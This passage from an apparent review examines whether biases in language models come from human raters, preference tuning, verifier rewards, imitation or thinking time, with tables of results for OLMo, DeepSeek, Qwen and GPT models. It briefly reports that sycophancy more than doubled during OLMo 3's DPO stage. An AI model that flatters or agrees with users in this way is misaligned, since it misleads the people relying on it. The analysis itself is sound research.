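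The judge is clearer for OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 260,000 pairs in the DPO data. For 125,000 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from the output of 23 open models with reasoning switched off. Another 125,000 came from delta learning, a rule of thumb that pairs an answer with one that should be clearly worse. The last 10,000 were synthetic multi-turn conversations. This mixture fits the chat version, OLMo 3 Instruct, better than the reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think.

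*Olmo 3* (2025) also describes using delta learning to train Think, with the aim of improving reasoning rather than matching human values. By then, imitating the available good answers no longer helped the model, but pairing them with much worse ones did, because DPO learns more from the difference between two answers than from the quality of either. The developers choose what to use as the worse answer, so no judge is needed.

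"Tuned on human feedback" is therefore a loose description of many chat models. Sycophancy more than doubled in the DPO stage of OLMo 3, even though GPT-4.1 and a heuristic, rather than people, had chosen nearly all the preference pairs. GPT-4.1 might favour agreement because OpenAI's raters did, or because of its own pretraining. A rise in bias after DPO shows that preference data can cause bias, but not that the bias came from human judgements.

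### A preference model inside the verifier stage

A preference reward model can influence RLVR without scoring any answer, because developers often use one to initialize PPO's value network, which predicts reward. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with PPO and list a reward model beside their final RLVR checkpoints, which suggests that they initialized the value network this way.

The verifier still decides the reward, but a setting called λ controls how much the updates rely on the value network's predictions. At λ = 1, the predictions serve only as a baseline and don't change the average direction of training. Below 1, a token also gets credit for leading to an unfinished answer that the network rates highly. Guo and colleagues give 0.95 as the default in most open PPO software. A value network that starts with a judge's preferences could then pass some of them to the model being trained,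 until real rewards correct the network's predictions. The effect is probably small and temporary. R1-Zero, R1 and Qwen3 avoid this problem because they were trained with GRPO, which has no value network.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports applying PPO to the best DPO checkpoints, with a reward only for correct answers. After the first pass, the 13-billion-parameter model scored below an earlier development version on two maths benchmarks, so the team ran a second pass on grade-school problems and a third on a harder set. A researcher could compare the checkpoints from these passes to see whether a bias keeps changing with more RLVR.

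Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the official training recipe for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters. They inserted thousands of documents into the last part of pretraining and measured how much more probability the model then assigned to them than to similar documents outside its training data. After SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR, 89% of the average effect remained. A document's probability is very different from a decision bias, but the result fits the idea that RLVR leaves much of what a model learned earlier in place. The re-run also shows that outsiders can repeat the whole recipe with the same data, order and random seeds, so someone could run it once with the DPO stage and once without, then compare the biases.

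### Distilled models

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek made six students by training Qwen and Llama models with SFT on the 800,000 samples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning. Researchers often use these students because they take much less compute to run than R1.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a poor test of how rewards affect bias because it never received a reward for its reasoning. It started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already tuned with human feedback, while the other five distilled R1 models started from base models. If it shows less bias than the original Llama, this may be because it imitates R1's style of answer. If it shows the same bias, that bias could be left over from Meta's tuning.

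Imitation also passes on more than correctness. A verifier gives one bit per answer, whereas SFT trains the student to reproduce every token of samples that average more than 5,000 tokens. If those samples tended to repeat the first number in a question, the student would learn that habit along with the solution. The verifier still has an indirect influence, because DeepSeek kept reasoning samples only if their answers were correct, but this filter did not apply to the general samples, which numbered about 178,000.

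DeepSeek also made two models that would allow a much better comparison. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero was trained from the same base model as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Comparing their biases would separate the effects of learning from rewards and learning by imitation. For the other model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, DeepSeek chose a base model released before OpenAI's o1 to ensure that its pretraining contained no text from reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's tuned version of the same base. Neither model is on DeepSeek's list of released weights.

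### When a language model does the checking

Rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form, so developers increasingly use language models as graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested open models as graders on answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Of the answers Qwen2.5-7B accepted, 84% were correct, but it accepted only 51% of the correct answers. A grader that misses about half the correct answers may favour those written in a familiar way.

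Stronger graders do better. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95% agreement as a grader on 168 test cases. Training with a strong grader helped most when answers were hard to check by rule, and less on competition problems with numerical answers.

A reference answer limits the influence of the grader's taste, but the grading instructions also affect the result. When DeepSeek-V3 graded some of R1's samples, its prompt required the answer to match the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, so a correct solution that used different reasoning could fail.

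Rubric rewards leave more room for judgement. A language model scores each answer against written criteria, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks such as giving advice or writing a report. Qwen3's general stage had separate scoring criteria for each kind of task, and the team also used automatically generated checklists to assess SFT answers. Suppose one criterion for budget advice is that the answer "takes account of the figures in the request". A model could earn that point by shifting its answer toward an irrelevant anchor in the request, even though no rater compared two answers. Someone chose the criteria, and a model judges whether the answer meets them, so a recent model labelled "RLVR" may still have human or AI judgement in its reward.

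### What closed models leave out

Outsiders can't do this kind of tracing for most commercial models. As of November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found no released post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The Qwen Team's comparison tables don't even list the architecture or size of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the data, a researcher can't establish whose preferences a reward model learned, whether preference tuning came before or after RLVR, or whether two models from one company share a base model. Even if OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o differ in bias, no one outside the company can attribute the difference to the reward.

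### Which pairs isolate the reward

The table ranks pairs of models by how cleanly comparing them would test the effect of the verifier's reward, and the lowest-ranked pairs don't test it at all. A high-ranked pair can still be a poor test of human raters' influence. For example, the top pair isolates the verifier's reward, but both models have already had preference tuning.

| Rank | Pair | What differs besides the reward | What a difference in bias could show |
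|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, before and after RLVR | Extra sampling and updating | The effect of RLVR on a chat model with preference tuning |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero | Long reasoning; the base model doesn't reliably answer as an assistant | The effect of a verifier's reward together with the reasoning it produces |
| 3 | R1-Zero and R1 | Rewritten examples and 800,000 SFT samples | The joint effect of SFT and mostly AI-made preferences, with both models thinking |
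| 4 | R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and long reasoning | Whether a chat model and a nearly rater-free model from one base differ |
| 5 | R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | Long reasoning and part of the SFT data | Little about raters, because DeepSeek-V3 supplied data and verdicts for R1 |
| 6 | OLMo 3 Think and Instruct | SFT examples, preference pairs and long reasoning | Little about raters, because both had DPO on largely synthetic pairs |
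| 7 | o1 and GPT-4o | Unknown | That the products differ, but not why |
| 8 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 800,000 samples to imitate; no new reward | The effect of imitating a reasoning model |
| 9 | Qwen3 with thinking on and off | Only the thinking; the weights and past rewards are identical | The effect of thinking before answering |

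## Biases on problems with a computable answer: probability puzzles, gambles and framing

On some tests of bias, the right answer can be calculated. A probability puzzle has one correct number. In a choice between gambles, each option has an expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. In a framing test, the same choice is described in two ways, so a model should choose the same option both times. Verifiers reward correct calculation, so if reasoning models show less bias on these tests, the obvious explanation is that they calculate better, rather than that their training lacked human raters.

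### Puzzles with one right answer

A cognitive reflection test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Early language models often made such mistakes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) credits Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) with showing that ChatGPT made far fewer. ChatGPT was tuned on human feedback and was not a reasoning model, so these errors had become much rarer before developers used verifiers at scale.

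Probability questions show the same trend. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from published experiments to 12 chat models released between 2022 and 2024, collecting about 100 answers per question from each model. Ten of the questions concern beliefs, such as how likely an event is given some evidence, and for most of them the rational answer follows from probability or logic. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. These last four, the larger models, never committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together more probable than one of them alone.

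All 12 models had been through RLHF. Whatever raters added to them, it didn't stop the newer ones from becoming more rational about probabilities.

### Memorised answers

The models may have seen the questions before. Psychologists have written about them for decades, usually with the correct answer, so a model could answer correctly without being able to apply the rule.

Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities instead of text. They gave it a classic conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses. After the researchers edited the problem without changing its logic, it chose wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. In 15,000 further responses across 30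 conjunction problems, Jev broke the conjunction rule, that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone, 54% of the time.

Jev is neither a chat model nor a reasoning model, so we can't infer from this result how much memorisation helped GPT-4 or Gemini. Memorisation also doesn't explain everything Jev got right, since it answered adapted versions of three reflection puzzles correctly every time. But a perfect score on a famous problem is poor evidence that a model can apply the rule behind it.

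Bini and colleagues also ran a test that no model could have memorised, because they generated the data themselves. They showed each model a chart of 40 values and asked it to forecast the next ones. Each value equalled the previous one multiplied by a number ρ, plus random noise. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20, and a forecast of 35 would imply a ρ of 0.7. The forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied values close to the true ρ. Three smaller models overestimated ρ, as people do. However, the larger models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. The improvement on belief questions therefore seems partly real, but it doesn't carry over to every version of a task.

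### Preferences that became more human-like

The other six questions in the same study concern preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble or wait for a larger payment. Across the four model families, the newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer these questions rationally, although they were 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. For example, Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the irrational answer typical of people on four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one.

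Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF contributes to this trend, because developers increasingly rely on it and it fits models to human preferences. This matches the rater-transfer hypothesis, but the study can't test it, because every model had RLHF and there were no base models for comparison. The newer large models also generally had more training text, and most had more parameters and a different architecture. More text about how people choose might produce the same trend.

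Calculation seems to matter for preferences as well. Each model had to label its reasoning as mainly intuitive or mainly analytical, and answers labeled analytical were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. These labels may be wrong, but the difference suggests that models trained to calculate before answering might behave quite differently on these questions.

### Three pairs of gambles

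Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and chat models directly. They tested 20 models, six of them intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3, and gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. They wrote three pairs of gambles that resemble classic experiments without copying them, which reduces the risk of memorisation. Each pair has a gain version and a loss version. The figures in brackets are expected values.

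| Pair | Option A | Option B | Better as a gain | Better as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 (33.00) | 34% chance of 96 (32.64) | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 (4,000) | 3,500 for certain (3,500) | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 (0.70) | 20% chance of 4 (0.80) | B | A |

The researchers varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether the prompt stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Together these variations made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

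Ge and colleagues recorded how often each model chose a given option on each question, then correlated these shares with the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlations were 0.86 to 1 for the frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the frontier chat models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

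The chat models' choices were only slightly closer to people's than the reasoning models' were. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, with a correlation of 0.42. Under the rater-transfer hypothesis, chat models should choose like people because raters passed on their own attitudes to risk. The result is only weak evidence against this hypothesis, since raters judge written answers, and the answers they prefer may not reflect how they would bet.

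The split between the two groups held when the researchers resampled the answers or reworded the opening of the prompt. But neither check used new gambles, and three pairs are a small basis for a general claim about risky choice.

### What a frame-consistency score rewards

Ge and colleagues also report that chat models are highly sensitive to whether a choice involves gains or losses, while reasoning models are not. Their measure is

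$$\text{frame consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big|\,p_{\text{gain}}(x) - (1 - p_{\text{loss}}(x))\,\big|$$

where *p_gain* and *p_loss* are the shares of answers that choose option A in the gain and loss versions, and the sum runs over the set *X* of questions.

In the second pair, the payoff maximiser always gambles in the gain version, because an expected gain of 4,000 is more than a certain gain of 3,500, so *p_gain* is 1. It never gambles in the loss version, because an expected loss of 4,000 is worse than a certain loss of 3,500, so *p_loss* is 0. The difference is |1 − (1 − 0)| = 0, which gives a perfect score of 1.

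Someone who accepts the certain gain but gambles to avoid the certain loss shows the pattern that made framing effects famous. This person has a *p_gain* of 0 and a *p_loss* of 1, so the difference is |0 − (1 − 1)| = 0 and the score is again 1. A cautious person who takes the certain option both times has a *p_gain* and a *p_loss* of 0, so the difference is 1 and the score is 0.

The formula gives this odd result because it rewards choices that flip when gains become losses. A payoff maximiser should flip, but winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. A stricter framing test keeps the outcomes the same. Bini and colleagues used such a question from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then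 chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. The table compares how the two studies would treat the same pattern of choices.

| Pattern | Frame consistency on pair 2 | Category in the $1,000 and $2,000 question |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on the gain, accept the certain loss | 1 | Other |
| Take the certain gain, gamble on the loss | 1 | Human-like and irrational |
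| Take the certain option both times | 0 | Rational |
| Gamble both times | 0 | Other |
| Toss a coin each time | 1 | A mixture |

This may explain why people seemed much less affected by framing than chat models, a result Ge and colleagues call surprising. A group of people whose choices are split almost evenly, or who show the classic framing effect, can score well on this formula, but a chat model that always chooses the safe option can't. The reasoning models' high scores are easier to trust because those models also make the same choices as the maximiser.

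On the stricter question, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the classic framing effect in every one of their 100 answers, and Llama 3 70B never did. All four are chat models trained with RLHF, so human feedback doesn't always produce this effect, though it may still contribute.

### Histories and explanations

The reasoning models' advantage depends partly on how clearly the prompt gives the numbers. When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, all the frontier models chose less like a payoff maximiser and more like people. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the chat models. But open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters also changed a great deal, especially the smallest. A model has to count and average the listed payoffs before it can compare the options, which gives a small model more chances to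 make a mistake. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw past payoffs.

Most chat models came closest to the maximiser when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, and asking for a mathematical explanation often made them worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a chat model without training in mathematical reasoning writes more without reasoning better. Another possible reason is that the prompt asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a chat model probably chooses a letter before it does any arithmetic. A reasoning model has usually done the arithmetic by then, even if the prompt asks only for a letter. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from when the calculation happens. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether explaining before choosing has a different effect from explaining afterwards.

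*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers offered 15 OpenAI models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 tokens on average, and a certain amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the certain option. The certain amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that gambles against 9 but takes a certain 10 has an estimated switching point of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. With built-in reasoning turned off, the earlier models came closer to this point when the prompt told them to explain their thinking before they answered.

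Later full-size models needed less help, moving from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, still without built-in reasoning. Models therefore don't need a long chain of thought to choose by expected value, at least when the sum is this simple. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to show whether verifiers, better pretraining or something else caused the change.

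### Where in training the difference appears

Pairs of open models give a better view of the cause. Ge and colleagues fitted a model of human choice, prospect theory, to each language model's answers. It first gives each option a subjective value *u*, then predicts the probability of choosing option A as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

β measures decisiveness, meaning how reliably the model picks the option with the higher subjective value. If option A is worth 0.1 more than option B on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, a model with β = 57 chooses A 99.7% of the time, while a model with β = 0.01 chooses almost at random. The researchers estimated β separately for gains and losses and capped it at 1,000. The table gives both estimates, gains first.

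| Chat and reasoning version | Stated odds, chat | Stated odds, reasoning | Histories, chat | Histories, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 | 0.01 / 2.45 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 | 17 / 2.84 | 668 / 585 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 4.80 / 1.29 | 1,000 / 466 |

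When the odds are stated, the reasoning model in every pair is more decisive than the chat model. Both Qwen chat models choose almost at random when the gambles involve losses. When given histories instead, the two newer reasoning models are still much more decisive than their chat counterparts, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is barely more decisive than its counterpart on gains and less decisive on losses.

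A model with a high β could still reliably prefer the worse option, but with stated odds the open reasoning models also correlated strongly with the payoff maximiser. The other fitted parameters are less reliable. For GPT-5.1, the estimate for the risk-attitude parameter is 0.87, which lies outside its 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Several combinations of parameters evidently fit the answers about equally well, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as precise.

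From these pairs, Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. That description is accurate but broad, because such training can include pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on worked solutions, training on preference pairs and rewards from a verifier. Most of the paired models differ in more than one of these. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, had both extra mathematical pretraining and a reward that combined a verifier's result with a learned score.

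The OLMo 3 checkpoints allow a finer comparison because the Allen Institute released one from each training stage. The entries are again β for gains and losses.

| Model and presentation | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think, stated odds | 1,000 / 509 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 32B Think, stated odds | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 7B Instruct, stated odds | 309 / 130 | 320 / 142 | 215 / 121 |
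| 7B Think, histories | 21.7 / 10.6 | 1,000 / 824 | 1,000 / 466 |
| 32B Think, histories | 418 / 355 | 1,000 / 563 | 1,000 / 235 |
| 7B Instruct, histories | 1.41 / 0.01 | 2.86 / 0.07 | 4.80 / 1.29 |

With stated odds, both Think models were already highly decisive after SFT, before any training on rewards. RLVR could hardly have made them more decisive, since β was at or near its cap. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR in these results and suggest that SFT is the main source of the difference between reasoning and chat versions.

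The row for the 7B Think model learning from histories fits that account poorly. During DPO, the model's β for gains rose from 21.7 to the cap of 1,000, and the correlation between the choices predicted by the choice model and the actual choices rose from 0.61 to 0.96. This change is too large to dismiss as noise in the answers, but it isn't a general effect of DPO, because the 32B model changed less and the Instruct model hardly changed. It also isn't evidence of human influence, since no rater judged the preference pairs for Think.

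The SFT explanation must also account for the order of training. The Allen Institute started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. The chat version therefore began with the reasoning version's decisiveness, but lost much of it after more SFT trained it to answer directly instead of reasoning at length. With stated odds, β fell from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses. With histories, it fell from 21.7 to 1.41 for gains and from 10.6 to 0.01 for losses.

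This could mean that imitating chat answers changed how the model weighs gambles, or that the model no longer had the chance to calculate before choosing. A simple test would be to have the Instruct checkpoint work out both expected values before it chooses. If it then matched Think, the difference would be mostly due to thinking time.

Human raters are an unlikely cause of the gap in OLMo 3, because it was already there after SFT, before the models had learned from any preference pairs. RLVR is just as unlikely a cause, at least when the odds are stated. Ge and colleagues didn't test a base model, so we don't know how it would have chosen.

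### Whether a rational agent must be risk-neutral

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, doesn't require a rational agent to ignore risk, but calling the payoff maximiser rational assumes that it does. Under the theory, an agent weighs how much each outcome is worth to them, and an extra 1,000 may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, the better option in the earlier choice between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000 depends on how much the person already has. For someone with 1,000 in savings, the certain option gives ln(4,500) = 8.41, which is better than the gamble's 0.8 × ln(6,000) + 0.2 × ln(1,000) = 8.34. With 5,000 in savings, the values are 9.05 and 9.07, so the gamble is slightly better. Both people apply the same rule correctly, but only the richer one chooses the option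 that maximises the expected payoff. A chat model that takes the 3,500 may be giving sensible advice to a person of modest means.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models often leave such considerations out. They tested nine models on bare gambles and on realistic scenarios with the same structure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated nearly every scenario as an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with strongly risk-averse choices in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. In one of these, a manager must choose a fund for teachers' pensions. In one response, Opus 5 noted that the risky fund had the higher average return, 7% against 6%, but chose the certain return because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them.

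It would be odd to call that a cognitive bias. The example also shows that it is possible to calculate expected value and still choose against it. Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 14 older and newer models. Of these models, 11 stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, and the stated value was rarely wrong. Older models tended to let the details of the scenario override the numbers. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. A fall in measured bias can therefore come partly from a model paying less attention to context, which is an improvement only if the context is irrelevant.

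The trend has exceptions even when gambles are stated only as sums of money. When the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8% less than that average for a guaranteed payment. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5% less to accepting about 15% less. Human text about large stakes or training to be careful could explain this growing caution, but Mikaelson and colleagues don't determine the cause.

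The order in which gambles are listed shouldn't affect which one a person chooses, whatever their attitude to risk, so testing for order effects avoids the dispute about risk. Ge and colleagues found that order had almost no effect on the frontier reasoning models and a strong effect on the chat models. This is the clearest evidence in their study that the reasoning models are less biased.

### Framing and seven other biases

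A larger survey of models gives a more mixed result. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 human-written scenarios. A program made 25 versions of each scenario by filling in its specifics, and the researchers presented every version at five levels of detail. They scored each model by the share of its answers that did not show the bias. This rule counts irrelevant answers as unbiased, which may inflate the scores of weak models.

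The table shows these percentages for reasoning models and for chat models of the same family and size.

| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 60.2 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Representativeness | 40.1 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Interpretation | 70.6 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.9 |
| Prospect theory | 66.4 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
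| Confirmation | 92.2 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Anchoring | 72.3 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 65.0 | 62.4 |
| Overattribution | 58.2 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 72.6 |
| Availability | 95.2 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 94.9 |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist framing better but show no comparable gains on other biases. In the Qwen family, the largest gain is indeed on framing, but QwQ-32B also gained 19 percentage points on representativeness (judging by stereotype) and 17 on interpretation (reading something good or bad into an ambiguous event). Its gains on anchoring, overattribution and availability were at most 5 points.

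The framing items help explain the large gain. One offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. A model can solve it by converting the first figure into an 89% success rate, which is easy for any model trained on mathematics. Scenarios whose two descriptions contain no numbers to convert are much harder, and framing effects in managerial vignettes can even reverse. Some of the other items have no clear right answer. The prospect theory example counts it as biased to choose a certain 100 coins over a gamble that averages 150, which again treats caution as an error. One representativeness item requires a model to ignore clothing when it guesses who is a therapist, although clothes give some information about a person's job.

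The results for the distilled models fit what the OLMo checkpoints suggest about SFT. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, yet it resisted framing better than any other open model in the survey. It therefore didn't need a verifier's reward to make this gain, though DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one. The distilled Llama, which started from a chat model, gained only 2 points on framing and became more prone to overattribution and representativeness. Imitating a reasoning model evidently doesn't reduce every bias, and the starting model seems to matter a lot.

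Chat models can also reach the same level without long reasoning. GPT-4.1 averaged 82.1% over the eight biases, almost the same as the 82.2% of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and slightly above QwQ-32B's 80.0%. o4-mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 on framing (94.1% to 81.0%) and led by even more on representativeness (71.9% to 52.7%), but GPT-4.1 did much better on overattribution (89.4% to 65.6%). So o4-mini's advantage extends beyond questions that a short calculation can settle, but not to every bias.

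## Anchoring and other decision biases with thinking switched on and off

A reasoning model differs from a chat model in two ways: it learned from a different reward, and it thinks at length before it answers. Some models let the user switch the thinking off, which makes it possible to separate the two. If *B* is a model's score on a bias test, then

$$B_{\text{reasoning, on}} - B_{\text{chat}} = \underbrace{(B_{\text{reasoning, on}} - B_{\text{reasoning, off}})}_{\text{thinking}} + \underbrace{(B_{\text{reasoning, off}} - B_{\text{chat}})}_{\text{training}}$$

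The thinking term is the difference between the same model's results with thinking on and off, so the weights and all past rewards stay the same. Any influence of human raters on the chat model belongs in the training term. In some reasoning models, thinking can't be switched off, and comparing one of those with its chat sibling gives only the sum of the two terms. The two terms aren't fully separate, because RLVR also shapes how a model thinks when thinking is on.

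### Seven models and thirty vignettes

Kraishan built an experiment around this distinction, using 30 vignettes from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Five vignettes test each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), availability (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing belief) and escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes escalation as the tendency of people responsible for a failing investment to persist with it.

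The reasoning models answered with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens, and the chat models answered without thinking. Each model received the control and treatment versions of every vignette ten times per setting. With an extra condition for anchoring, the total was 12,350 calls. The table compares the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction. A positive difference means more bias in the reasoning model.

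| Developer | Reasoning model | Compared with | Same weights | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | Yes | about +0.03 | −0.024 to +0.088 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, thinking on | GPT-5.1, thinking off | Yes | +0.056 | −0.014 to +0.140 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | No | +0.026 | −0.013 to +0.070 |
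| Alibaba | Qwen3, thinking version | Qwen3, instruct version | No | +0.015 | −0.046 to +0.079 |
| All four | | | | +0.031 | −0.010 to +0.074 |

The reasoning model scored slightly higher for bias in every family, but the pooled difference could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The pooled interval allows a reduction in bias of at most 0.010, or about 4% of the average magnitude in three of the four comparison models (0.24 to 0.29). These figures are averages over six biases, so a fall in one could offset a rise in another.

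The Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons measure the effect of thinking alone. Kraishan counts Claude with and without thinking as two of the seven models, so the panel has six sets of weights. The DeepSeek and Qwen rows show only the combined effect of thinking and training. Subtracting the Claude result from the DeepSeek result may not isolate the effect of training, because thinking may affect the two families differently. The DeepSeek pair is also weak evidence about the effect of raters, since V3 supplied some of R1's training data and judged its preference pairs.

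### Thinking requested and thinking done

A limit on thinking tokens is only a request, so Kraishan recorded how many tokens each model actually used. The table gives the averages.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

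Only Claude's thinking followed the token limit, and it used less than a tenth of the largest allowance. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level instead of a token limit, and the gateway that passed on the requests effectively turned all three positive limits into one level. R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limit. At 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's went over it. Both models also kept thinking when told not to, so Kraishan left their zero-limit answers out of the analysis.

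The study therefore relates bias to the number of tokens each model used. No model's bias fell reliably as its thinking got longer. For Claude, the size of the bias changed by +0.003 per doubling of tokens (p = .372). For GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but GPT-5.1 either didn't think or used a little over 100 tokens, so this result repeats the on-off comparison and isn't evidence about longer thinking.

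The Qwen3 estimate was a fall of 0.066 per doubling, which would be a large benefit if it were real. It may well be noise (p = .213), but the study can't rule out a substantial benefit for Qwen3. The study also doesn't cover long deliberation, since the highest average for any vignette and setting was about 3,400 tokens.

### The direction of each bias

The signed scores, which are positive when a model moves in the direction typical of people, were stranger. The p-values in the table account for Kraishan having tested six biases.

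| Bias | Average signed score | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were negative in all seven, though only the framing result is statistically reliable.

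Five vignettes per bias is very few. Loss aversion has the largest average in the table, but the effect varies so much between its vignettes that the interval includes zero. Thousands of extra calls wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same five vignettes more precisely. Contrary to Kraishan's argument, the choice of vignettes alone could make all seven models lean the same way, because every model answered the same five and a quirk in their wording might push all of them in one direction.

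### Whether the reversals are real

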